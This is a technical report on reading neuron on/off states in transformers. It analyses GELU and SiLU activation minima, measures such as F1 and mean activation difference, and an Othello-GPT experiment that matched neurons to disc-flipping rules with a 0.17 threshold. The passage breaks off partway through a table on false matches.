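# Reading neuron on and off states from activation distributions in transformer models

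## What "on" and "off" mean for a neuron under ReLU, GELU and SiLU

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and updates those lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, made up of many small units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often call a neuron "on" when the input meets some condition, such as the token being a year, and "off" otherwise. Their evidence is usually statistical. They run the model on many inputs and compare the neuron's outputs on those that meet the condition with its outputs on the rest.

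How much such a comparison shows depends on each neuron's activation function. Under ReLU, an off neuron outputs exactly zero, so no cutoff is needed. GELU and SiLU, which have largely replaced ReLU in language models, give mostly small negative outputs for negative inputs, where ReLU gives zero. "Off" therefore has to be defined for these neurons, and published studies have not all used the same definition.

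### What a neuron computes

Interpretability researchers call the list of numbers for each token the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLPs change it only by adding vectors to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the MLP's part in detail. The model first normalises the residual stream: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift (Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction). Each neuron has one input weight per entry of the normalised vector. Multiplying entries by weights and summing gives the pre-activation, z. Some models also add a constant, the bias. A fixed nonlinear function then turns z into a second number, the activation a. Finally the model multiplies the neuron's output weights,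 a vector as long as the residual stream, by a. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors over all its neurons:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the output vector of neuron i, a term from *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026). For example, suppose the normalised vector is (1.2, −1.2, 0) and the neuron's input weights are (1, 0.5, 2). The pre-activation is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, which GELU turns into about 0.44. If vᵢ is (0, 1, −1), the neuron adds (0, 0.44, −0.44) to the residual stream.

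Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" for the number that comes out of the nonlinearity, while *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses it for the pair of input and output weights. In this report, "neuron" means the whole unit.

The nonlinearity is also the reason to look at single neurons. Ferrando and colleagues explain that without it, one could rotate the vector of hidden values and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix without changing the network's output. No individual coordinate would then be special. A function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom, which makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own but doesn't guarantee that they do.

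### ReLU, where "off" is exact

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so an off neuron's output vector is multiplied by zero and adds nothing. "On" can mean that the pre-activation is positive, that the activation is positive, or that the activation is non-zero, and under ReLU these definitions are equivalent. A histogram of activations has a spike at exactly zero and a tail to the right, and counting the non-zero values shows how often the neuron is on.

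Descriptions of MLPs often apply this picture to other activation functions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes the MLP output as "a weighted sum of the value vectors of all activated neurons", where "value vector" is another name for the output vector. This is true under ReLU, since every other neuron adds nothing to the sum. Under GELU or SiLU, a neuron adds nothing only if z is exactly 0, so "activated" has to mean something else.

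### GELU and SiLU

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defined GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid.

ReLU, GELU and SiLU all have the form z·F(z), where F(z) lies between 0 and 1. In *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, Rossi (2026) interprets this form as the average output of a neuron that passes on z if z exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. A threshold fixed at 0 gives ReLU. If the threshold is drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, the average output is z times the probability that the threshold is below z, which is GELU. Drawing the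 threshold from the logistic distribution instead gives SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel motivated GELU similarly, as the expected output when the input is kept with probability Φ(z) and dropped otherwise. GELU is therefore an average over the on and off states, and at z = −1 the on state still has a weight of 16%.

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
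| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1.278 | 0 | −0.129 | −0.278 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.752 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.241 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) includes the identity GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, which gives a check on the GELU column. At z = 1, 0.841 + 0.159 = 1. The identity also holds for SiLU. For positive z, the output of either function is below z by the size of its negative output at −z.

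GELU's lowest point follows from its slope, Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density (the bell curve itself). At the minimum the slope is zero:

Φ(z) + zφ(z) = 0

Φ and φ are positive everywhere, so Φ(z) + zφ(z) = 0 requires a negative z. At z = −0.75 the left side is 0.2266 − 0.2259, just above zero, and at z = −0.76 it is 0.2236 − 0.2271, just below. The solution is z ≈ −0.752, and *Tempo* (Andoorveedu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives it as −0.75179. Replacing Φ(z) with −zφ(z) in the formula for GELU gives an output of −z²φ(z) ≈ −0.565 × 0.301 ≈ −0.170 at that point.

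GELU's slope is zero at only one point. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the second derivative as φ(z)(2 − z²), which is positive between −√2 and √2 and negative outside that range. The slope therefore starts near zero far to the left, falls until z = −√2, rises through zero until z = √2, and then falls toward 1.

Elfwing and colleagues report that SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28. To three decimals, the minimum is −0.278 at z = −1.278. The decimals match because SiLU's derivative is zero where σ(z) = 1 + 1/z, which makes the output, zσ(z), equal to z + 1.

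Some code approximates GELU, and Hendrycks and Gimpel gave two approximations. The tanh version stays within 0.0005 of the exact function at every z in the table and has the same minimum to three decimals. The other, z·σ(1.702z), has a minimum of −0.164, which matters when setting a threshold from the lowest possible output.

### What an activation reveals about its pre-activation

Φ(z) and σ(z) are always positive, so a GELU or SiLU activation has the same sign as its pre-activation z. Anyone with only the stored activations can therefore recover the sign of every pre-activation, except where rounding erases it. At z = −6, for example, the exact GELU output is about −6 × 10⁻⁹, which a 16-bit half-precision number stores as zero. In gated neurons the signs can differ, because these neurons multiply the activation by a second weighted sum, which may be negative. Zero is also a natural dividing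 line because Φ and σ both equal one half there, so a neuron passes on more than half of a positive pre-activation and less than half of a negative one.

The size of a negative pre-activation z generally can't be recovered from the output of GELU or SiLU, because each output between the function's minimum and zero comes from two values of z, one on either side of the minimum. GELU gives −0.100 at z ≈ −0.25 and again at z ≈ −1.50, and SiLU gives −0.200 at z ≈ −0.54 and z ≈ −2.40. An input that almost turned the neuron on can therefore produce the same output as one with a much more negative pre-activation.

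Two methods for running these functions backwards depend on extra information that a file of saved activations lacks. Andoorveedu and colleagues wanted to save memory in training by discarding z and recomputing it from the activation. GELU does not allow this by itself, so their method also stores which side of the minimum each z came from. In *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the pre-activation that would produce a desired activation. For GELU and SiLU, they search each side of the minimum and keep the candidate closer to the pre-activation they started from.

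When the pre-activation z is far below the point where GELU or SiLU reaches its minimum, the output is close to zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that for any positive x, the size of GELU's output at −x is less than φ(x), the standard normal density, which shrinks very fast as x grows. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. About 85% of its GELU activations then lie between −0.05 and 0, and the histogram looks much like that of a ReLU neuron that is usually off. With SiLU, only about 7% of activations fall in that band. Far below the minimum, SiLU's output is within 0.01 of zero once z is below roughly −6.5, compared with −2.7 for GELU.

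A second, smaller peak can appear at the left edge of the histogram. GELU is nearly flat around its minimum, so all pre-activations from about −1.09 to −0.47 give outputs between −0.17 and −0.15. This shape alone can produce the peak, which need not correspond to any distinct group of inputs.

There are at least two reasonable definitions of "on". A neuron can count as on if z, and so the activation, is above zero, or only if the activation exceeds some threshold. These definitions can differ for weak positive values. At z = 0.1 the GELU output is 0.054, which is on by sign, but it moves the residual stream only about a third as far as the −0.159 that the same neuron outputs at z = −1, where it is off. Whether trained models use such negative outputs is an empirical question.

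How often the disagreement arises depends on how large the pre-activations are. For large positive or negative z, GELU and ReLU agree almost exactly, so little is lost by treating a neuron as either on or off. Rossi trained a small image classifier with a function that resembles GELU near zero but is exactly 0 below −1.25 and exactly z above 1.25. On average, 88.6% of pre-activations fell between those limits, where a neuron is neither fully off nor fully on, while 9.4% fell below and 2.0% above. This is weak evidence about large language models, whose pre-activations may spread much further, but it does mean that a clean split can't be assumed.

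### Rules and the measures that test them

Reducing an activation to on or off discards its size, but researchers accept this loss because it lets them make claims they can check. The claim that a neuron is on exactly when the token is a year is easier to refute than the claim that it has something to do with dates, because it predicts whether the neuron is on for every new token, and each wrong prediction counts against it.

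The condition in such a statement is a rule, which is either true or false of each input. An input is rule-active if the rule is true of it and rule-inactive otherwise. For example, under the rule "the token is a year", "1987" is rule-active and "table" is rule-inactive.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 tokens, 100 are years, and a neuron is on, by whatever definition, for 80 of the years and 40 of the other 900 tokens. Its firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is on, is 12% overall, 80% on rule-active inputs (the years) and 4.4% on rule-inactive ones (the other tokens). (Hendrycks and Gimpel use "firing rate" in an older sense, for the output of a sigmoid neuron on a single input.) Precision is the share of "on" cases in which the rule holds, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of rule-active inputs on which the neuron is on, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The F1 score is the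 harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. It is high only when both precision and recall are high. A neuron that is on for every token has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 is only 0.18.

F1 also depends on how common the rule is in the data. If the neuron behaved the same way but only 10 of the 1,000 tokens were years, it would be on for 8 years and 44 other tokens. Precision would drop to 0.15, and F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.26. An F1 score from a data set in which half the inputs are rule-active may therefore be a poor guide to F1 on ordinary text.

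A linear probe is a separate classifier that a researcher fits to a model's internal vectors. For the year rule, it might have one weight for each entry of the residual stream, chosen so that the weighted sum is positive for years and negative for other tokens. A neuron's pre-activation is a similar weighted sum, taken after normalisation, but the model learned its weights during training. A probe that works shows that the information is present in a simple form, though the model may never use it.

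Ablation tests whether a model uses a neuron. The researcher overwrites the neuron's activation while the model runs and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over some set of inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 2.0 on each of the 100 years and −0.1 on each of the 900 other tokens, so its mean is 0.11. On a year, zero ablation lowers the activation by 2.0 and mean ablation lowers it by 1.89. On any other token, they raise it by 0.1 and 0.21. For a ReLU neuron, zero ablation switches the neuron off and has no effect on inputs where it was already off. Under GELU or SiLU, zero ablation replaces a negative output with 0, so it can change the model's predictions even on inputs where the neuron was off by either definition.

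## The 0.17 threshold: matching neurons to flipping rules in a model that plays Othello

Rules are easier to test in a board game than in ordinary text, because a program can decide for every position whether a rule holds. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour.

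### Othello-GPT and its board probes

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that it has 25 million parameters (learned weights), with 2,048 neurons in each layer. The neurons use the GELU activation function. Most later work studies the version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. This version receives only the squares played so far, never the board, and its training does not reward winning.

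On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games doesn't explain this low error rate. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree, and trained again, the error rate was still only 0.02%. The model's full set of predictions is less accurate than its top choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves and found that the total grows over the game, to 7.1% at move 58.

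Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes reach 99.6% accuracy if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. The labels matter because a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover "black", a probe has to detect "mine on black's turn, or yours on white's turn", and no weighted sum of ownership and turn can do that.

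*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the same model. Linear probes scored 98.6% for mine/theirs/empty and 74.5% for black/white/empty. The paper also estimated a baseline for how much of the board can be predicted from where discs were placed, without working out any flips. The linear black/white probe scored below this baseline, while the mine/theirs probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over it, so the board state that linear probes decode includes the flips.

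The model also uses this board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the model's predictions then had 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports error counts near zero from similar edits, even when several squares were changed at once.

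Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to read whether a disc flipped on the latest move. Its F1 score rises from 0.75 at the first layer they tested to 0.97 at the sixth. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped, the average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board without that flip. So the model represents flips and uses them, but the probe doesn't show how the model computes them. Nanda and colleagues point out that the model can't update the board one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only 8 layers.

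### From one neuron to a family of rules

Jim Maar studied how the model computes flips in his bachelor's thesis and published the results in February 2025. He proposed that attention and the MLPs handle different steps. Most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and Maar suggested that they copy each disc's colour forward from earlier positions, giving extra weight to moves on which the disc flipped. To test this, he reduced the attention layers' input to a few probe directions and the average residual stream. The resulting output agreed with the real output on a disc's owner 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, position and tile. Copying recovers roughly the board before the latest move, so the MLPs would then have to add the new disc and flip the discs it traps.

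Maar labels discs from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The discs of the player who has just moved are therefore "yours", and a flip turns "mine" into "yours".

Maar got his idea for the MLPs from tracing a single flip. At position 19 of one game, the attention part of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) pushed the reading for tile D3 toward "mine". The MLP in the same layer then correctly pushed it toward "flipped" and "yours". Maar took the vector each neuron added to the residual stream and measured how far it pointed in the "D3 is flipped" direction. The change came from one neuron, L1N1411 (neuron 1411 of layer 1).

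He then projected the neuron's weights onto the probe directions. If a neuron's input weights point along "C2 is yours", its pre-activation rises when C2 is yours. If its output weights point along "D3 is flipped", turning the neuron on makes the probe more likely to read D3 as flipped. The projections suggested that L1N1411 turns on when a disc lands on F5, G6 or H7 and traps a diagonal line of discs ending at C2.

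Maar generalised this into a family of rules. Each rule has an end tile that is "yours", one of eight directions, and a number n of discs to flip, from 1 to 6. It is true if a line from the new disc in that direction crosses n "mine" discs and then reaches the end tile. The drawing shows the rule with end tile C2, direction up-left and n = 2:

```
     0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
A    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
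B    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
C    .  .  Y  .  .  .  .  .
D    .  .  .  M  .  .  .  .
E    .  .  .  .  M  .  .  .
F    .  .  .  .  .  N  .  .
G    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
H    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

N marks the new disc, M a "mine" disc and Y a "yours" disc. The rule does not depend on squares marked with a dot. D3 and E4 both flip.

L1N1411 appears to respond to three of these rules, in which a disc on F5 flips two others, a disc on G6 flips three, and a disc on H7 flips four. The rule with n = 1 can never be true because the new disc would have to land on E4, one of the four starting squares. Counting every line that fits on the board gives 1,036 rules, of which 960 don't need a new disc on a starting square.

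### Matching neurons to rules

Maar compared every rule with every neuron over 10,000 games. For each pair, he calculated the mean activation difference, which is the neuron's average activation when the rule was true minus its average when the rule was false. He counted the neuron as matching the rule if the difference was above 0.17. For example, a neuron that averages 0.60 when the rule is true and −0.05 when it is false has a difference of 0.65, so it matches. If it averaged only 0.08 when the rule was true, the difference would be 0.13 and it would not match.

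He chose 0.17 because GELU's minimum is about −0.17. He took a difference of more than 0.17 between the two averages as evidence that the neuron is positive when the rule is true and negative otherwise. That inference needs further justification, because two averages don't show how the individual activations are spread.

In each layer, most rules matched few or no neurons. Some matched many, especially in later layers. A rule with no match in one layer may have one in another, so missing matches alone aren't strong evidence against the idea.

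The handfuls aren't strong evidence for it either. With 960 possible rules and 2,048 neurons, each layer has nearly two million pairs. If one pair in a thousand passed the threshold for reasons unrelated to flipping, each layer would have about 2,000 false matches, or about two per rule.

Sample size is less of a concern for most rules. The 10,000 games contain up to 590,000 positions, and every move makes at least one rule true, so a rule is true in at least 600 positions on average. But rules for flipping five or six discs in one direction are true much less often, so a few unusual games could shift their averages.

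### Keeping only the matched neurons

A match shows that a neuron's average activation is higher when a rule is true. Maar wanted to know whether the matched neurons also compute which pieces flip. For each move, his program worked out which rules were true, kept the neurons that matched those rules, and mean-ablated the others. He then applied the flipped probe to the residual stream at the end of the layer.

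He scored only the tiles whose reading changed in that layer of the normal model, whether from "not flipped" to "flipped" or the other way. The score was the share of these tiles for which the ablated model gave the same new reading as the normal one. As a baseline, he mean-ablated every neuron. The baseline can still get some tiles right because attention can change readings without the neurons.

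Keeping the matched neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later layers, where the method kept many neurons. This exception only weakly supports the rules, because keeping more of the MLP should bring the run closer to the normal model whichever neurons are kept, and Maar reports no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

In another version, Maar also replaced each kept neuron's activation with its average over the inputs where the rule was true. This tests the on/off picture more strictly, because each kept neuron then has a single "on" value, regardless of its exact activation on the current move. He does not exempt this version from his negative conclusion.

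He had expected the experiment to succeed because he had seen several weight patterns like that of L1N1411 and had traced flips in two randomly chosen situations to single neurons. He had also confirmed that the ablation worked as expected for L1N1411. Afterwards he wrote that his matching criterion could have been stricter, and that his code might contain a bug, since he had thoroughly checked only that neuron. He concluded that he should have picked some rules at random and checked their matched neurons in example situations before running a large experiment. If he continued, he would start with a single tile or rule and study the flips that the ablated model gets wrong.

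Maar considered the result mild evidence against a 2024 proposal by Jennifer Lin and colleagues that individual neurons in Othello-GPT carry out interpretable rules, though he noted that he had tested only one set of rules. Singh and colleagues later cited him for "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. That description fits his account of attention, but the flipping circuit he proposed for the MLPs failed.

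### Wrong neurons or too few neurons

The experiment could have failed because Maar misread the neurons, or because he read them correctly but they can't flip discs without other neurons.

There is a serious risk of misreading a neuron, because the criterion can't distinguish a neuron that tracks a whole rule from one that tracks only part of it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1.0 whenever a disc lands on F5 and 0 otherwise. The rule in the drawing is true only when a disc has just landed on F5, so the neuron's average on rule-active inputs is 1.0. A disc lands on F5 in only about one position in 60, so the average on the other inputs is about 0.02. The difference of 0.98 is nearly six times the threshold, although the neuron's activation doesn't depend on C2, D3 or E4. The neuron would also match all 16 other rules in which the new disc lands on F5. Neurons like this could explain why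 some rules have many matches.

The criterion also doesn't account for output weights, so a matched neuron may not flip anything. When Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they detected that tile G2 had flipped, only two of the top four pushed the board reading for G2 toward the other player. The other two did something else related to G2. Conversely, a neuron with large output weights could flip a disc with an activation difference of only 0.1, and Maar's method would wrongly ablate it.

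Reading a few neurons correctly may also not be enough. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines L1N421, a neuron in the same layer as Maar's example. When a disc lands on A4 and the two squares below it, B4 and C4, are occupied, this neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" (another name for "yours"). In the position where the case study begins, L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change in the reading for C4, and the next two neurons supplied about 30%. If other flips are similar, keeping one or two correctly matched neurons would often leave the push too weak to change the reading.

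L1N421 also turns on when it shouldn't. Cao and colleagues describe a neuron in this layer that fires after a flanking move (one that traps discs) and flips the trapped discs. L1N421, however, doesn't detect whether the discs below A4 are trapped. In 13 of the 50 games in the case study, B4 or C4 did not become "theirs" when a disc landed on A4. The neuron stayed off in the 6 games where one of those squares was empty, but it turned on in the 7 where one or both should have been "mine". The model still reached the right reading in all 7, though in 6 of them not until layer 3 or 4.

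Later corrections of this kind matter for Maar's test because his rules describe only discs that flip. No rule describes a neuron that changes a mistaken "flipped" back to "not flipped", yet his score counted changes in both directions. Even if he had read every matched neuron correctly, his method could have ablated the neurons that make these corrections. It also removed many small effects. If five neurons match the rules that are true on a given move, the other 2,043 in the layer all output constants.

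Two smaller experiments on a single rule would help distinguish the explanations. The first is to ablate only the matched neurons. If the reading for D3 hardly changes when the rule in the drawing is true, those neurons probably contribute little to the flip, although others might compensate for their loss. The second is to start with only the matched neurons active and restore others in order of their contribution to "D3 is flipped". If the flip returns after a few additions, the matched set was too small, and researchers can then check whether the 0.17 threshold missed the added neurons or whether they follow some other rule.

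## What a difference in means proves about a neuron's sign

In the flipping experiment, Maar assumed that a neuron with a mean activation difference above 0.17 is positive when the rule is true and negative when it is false. A difference that large does show that the neuron's average activation is positive when the rule is true, but not that the average is negative when the rule is false. In neither case does it establish the sign of the neuron's output on individual inputs.

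### Why the rule-active mean must be positive

Call the average activation on rule-active inputs A₁ and the average on rule-inactive inputs A₀, so that the mean activation difference is D = A₁ − A₀. GELU's lowest output is −0.16997, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. A₀ is therefore at least −0.16997. If D is above 0.17, then

A₁ = D + A₀ > 0.17 − 0.16997 > 0

The proof makes no assumption about the rule, the number of inputs or how the activations vary. The cutoff can't be much lower. If every rule-inactive input had a pre-activation of −0.752, A₀ would be −0.17, and a neuron with a difference of 0.16 would have a rule-active mean of −0.01.

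The cutoff for other activation functions is also the depth of the function's minimum. It is 0 for ReLU, so any positive difference proves that the neuron is on for at least some rule-active inputs. It is 0.28 for SiLU. A cutoff of 0.17 would be too low for SiLU, because averages of −0.05 and −0.27 are both negative but differ by 0.22. Gated neurons have no such cutoff, because their activations have no lower bound.

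The argument also works with the classes swapped. A difference below −0.17 means that A₀ is above zero, so the neuron is positive on average when the rule is false. The flipping experiment counted only positive differences, so it would have excluded a neuron that switches off when a rule becomes true.

### Why the rule-inactive mean need not be negative

Suppose a neuron outputs 0.90 on every rule-active input and 0.60 on every other input, which under GELU takes pre-activations of about 1.05 and 0.77. The difference is 0.30, well above the cutoff, yet the neuron is never off. Adding the same amount to both averages doesn't change their difference, so D alone can't show whether either average is above or below zero. The proof for A₁ works only because GELU has a lowest output. GELU has no highest output, so a large D doesn't imply that A₀ is negative.

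The test can also reject a neuron that is on exactly when the rule is true. If the activation is +0.05 on every input where the rule is true and −0.10 on every other input, its sign always matches the rule, but the difference in means is only 0.15.

Only weak neurons can be missed this way. When the sign separates the classes perfectly, D is the rule-active mean plus the absolute value of the rule-inactive mean, so a neuron can be missed only if its rule-active mean is 0.17 or less. GELU outputs 0.17 at a pre-activation of about 0.28.

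### How a mostly negative neuron gets a positive mean

A₁ can be positive even when the neuron is off for most rule-active inputs. For example, if the neuron outputs 3.0 on one rule-active input in ten and −0.10 (off) on the other nine, A₁ is 0.21. This can easily happen with GELU because its positive outputs can be arbitrarily large, while its negative outputs never go below −0.17.

The same thing happens with an ordinary bell-shaped spread of pre-activations. Suppose the pre-activations Z in one class follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their average GELU activation is

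E[GELU(Z)] = μΦ(μ/√(1+σ²)) + (σ²/√(1+σ²))·φ(μ/√(1+σ²))

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived this formula to track how uncertainty in a network's input spreads through its layers. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) contains a short proof, which begins by splitting Z into μ and Z − μ:

E[ZΦ(Z)] = μE[Φ(Z)] + E[(Z − μ)Φ(Z)]

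For the first term, let X be a standard normal variable independent of Z. Φ(Z) is the probability that X falls below Z, so E[Φ(Z)] is the probability that X − Z is negative. Since X − Z is normal with mean −μ and variance 1 + σ², this probability is Φ(μ/√(1+σ²)).

For the second term, the density p of Z satisfies (z − μ)p(z) = −σ²p′(z). Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to Φ, whose derivative is φ. The result is

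E[(Z − μ)Φ(Z)] = σ²E[φ(Z)]

E[φ(Z)] is the derivative of E[Φ(Z)] with respect to μ. Differentiating Φ(μ/√(1+σ²)) gives φ(μ/√(1+σ²))/√(1+σ²), and substituting this completes the formula. As a check, when σ is 0 the formula reduces to μΦ(μ), which is GELU(μ).

| μ | σ | Share of inputs with z above 0 | Mean GELU activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2% | −0.13 |
| −1 | 1 | 16% | −0.02 |
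| −1 | 2 | 31% | 0.32 |
| −1 | 3 | 37% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.09 |

Suppose the pre-activations have μ = −1 and σ = 2 on inputs where the rule is true, and μ = −3 and σ = 1 on the rest. The average activations are then 0.32 and −0.02. Both have the expected signs, and their difference of 0.34 is twice the cutoff, but the neuron is off on 69% of the inputs where the rule is true.

If the rule-active distribution instead has μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, the neuron is on for half of the rule-active inputs rather than 31%, but the difference falls to 0.11 and the neuron fails the test. The difference in means can therefore rank two neurons in the opposite order from their firing rates.

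Neurons with the same negative average can also be on for very different shares of inputs. With σ = 1, the average is −0.02 for both μ = −1 and μ = −3, but the neuron is on for 16% of inputs in the first case and 0.1% in the second. If μ stays at −1 and σ rises past about 1.07, the average turns positive, although the neuron is on for only 17.5% of inputs at that point.

A minority of large positive pre-activations outweighs the rest under both GELU and ReLU, so GELU's negative outputs are not the cause. Wright and colleagues give the ReLU version of the formula as μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), which comes to 0.40 for μ = −1 and σ = 2.

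Wright and colleagues assume a normal distribution to make the calculation possible. They cite earlier work that loosely justifies this by the central limit theorem, since a pre-activation is a sum of many terms. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose Φ for GELU because neuron inputs tend to be roughly normal. The pre-activations of a neuron that detects a rule may well have two peaks across all inputs, so the example uses a separate normal distribution for each class. A trained neuron's pre-activations can deviate from normal in either class, so the table illustrates what is possible and can't replace a count of the positive inputs.

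### What the largest activation adds

A researcher who knows the neuron's largest activation, M, can say a little more. Let p be the share of rule-active inputs on which the activation is positive. Those inputs contribute at most pM to the average and the others contribute nothing or less, so A₁ ≤ pM and

p ≥ A₁/M

If A₁ is 0.60 and M is 3, the neuron is on for at least 20% of rule-active inputs. If we know only D, we have to use D − 0.17 in place of A₁. When D is 0.30 and M is still 3, the neuron is on for at least about 4% of those inputs.

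A negative average sets a minimum on how often the neuron is off. No activation is below −0.17, so if a class has an average of −0.16, the neuron must be off on at least 0.16/0.17, or 94%, of that class's inputs. The bound is weaker when the average is closer to zero. In the example with μ = −3 and σ = 1, the average is −0.02, which guarantees only that the neuron is off on at least 12% of inputs, although the true share is 99.9%.

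To prove that the rule-inactive mean A₀ is negative, D would have to be greater than M, because A₀ = A₁ − D and A₁ is at most M. But D can't exceed M + 0.17. For a neuron whose largest activation is 3, D would have to be between 3 and 3.17, which requires an average of at least 2.83 across all rule-active inputs. Few neurons would qualify, and the proof is unnecessary anyway, because anyone who has calculated D has already calculated A₀ and can look at its sign.

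### How measures based on means perform in practice

Averages have misled researchers before about how units respond to individual inputs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, using its units' activations on 721,536 correctly classified photographs. One measure takes a unit's average activation on a category, subtracts its average on all other photographs, and divides the result by the sum of the two averages. Gale and colleagues found that this measure overstated selectivity. The units that looked most selective missed many photographs of their category, responded to many others, or both.

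Dividing by their sum creates a further problem under GELU, because one of the averages can be negative. The index can't exceed 1 with ReLU, but it is about 1.14 in the example with averages of 0.32 and −0.02.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the mean activation difference and 17 other measures. In one test, they took a rule that described a neuron well and deleted half of its "true" labels at random. This makes the description worse, so a reliable measure should give it a lower score. The F1 score fell noticeably for about 94% of real neurons in vision and language models, but the mean activation difference fell noticeably for only about 60%.

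A rule can produce a large difference in means even if it covers only a small part of what turns the neuron on. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when a rule is true, which happens on 1% of inputs, and 0 otherwise. The difference is 1. If we delete half the labels that mark the rule as true, the neuron's output still averages 1 on the inputs that keep the label. It averages only 0.005 on the rest, because few of them are mislabelled, so the difference drops only to 0.995. The neuron that responds to any disc on F5 passes the 0.17 test for the same reason.

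Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew, mostly in the final layer of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, the mean activation difference scored 0.70, F1 0.81 and ordinary correlation 0.88. They caution that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from those in hidden layers.

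### Rare rules and 17 million comparisons

So far the averages have been exact, but in practice they are estimated from a sample, and for a rare rule A₁ may be computed from very few inputs. Each flipping rule in Othello specifies the square where the new disc lands, and a disc can land on a square only once per game, so a rule can be true at most once per game. If the games are independent, a rule's active inputs are also independent, but 10,000 games provide at most 10,000 of them.

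The standard error measures the uncertainty in an average. It equals the standard deviation of the activations divided by the square root of the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has no real connection to the rule and its activations have a standard deviation of 1 on rule-active inputs. The rule-inactive inputs are so numerous that their average adds almost no error to the difference in means. The table uses a normal approximation, which is rough for small samples. Its last column gives the expected number of false matches if all 16,384 neurons in Othello-GPT were unconnected to the rule in this way.

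| Rule-active inputs | Standard error | Chance that D exceeds 0.17 | False matches per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 30% | 4,800 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 20% | 3,200 |
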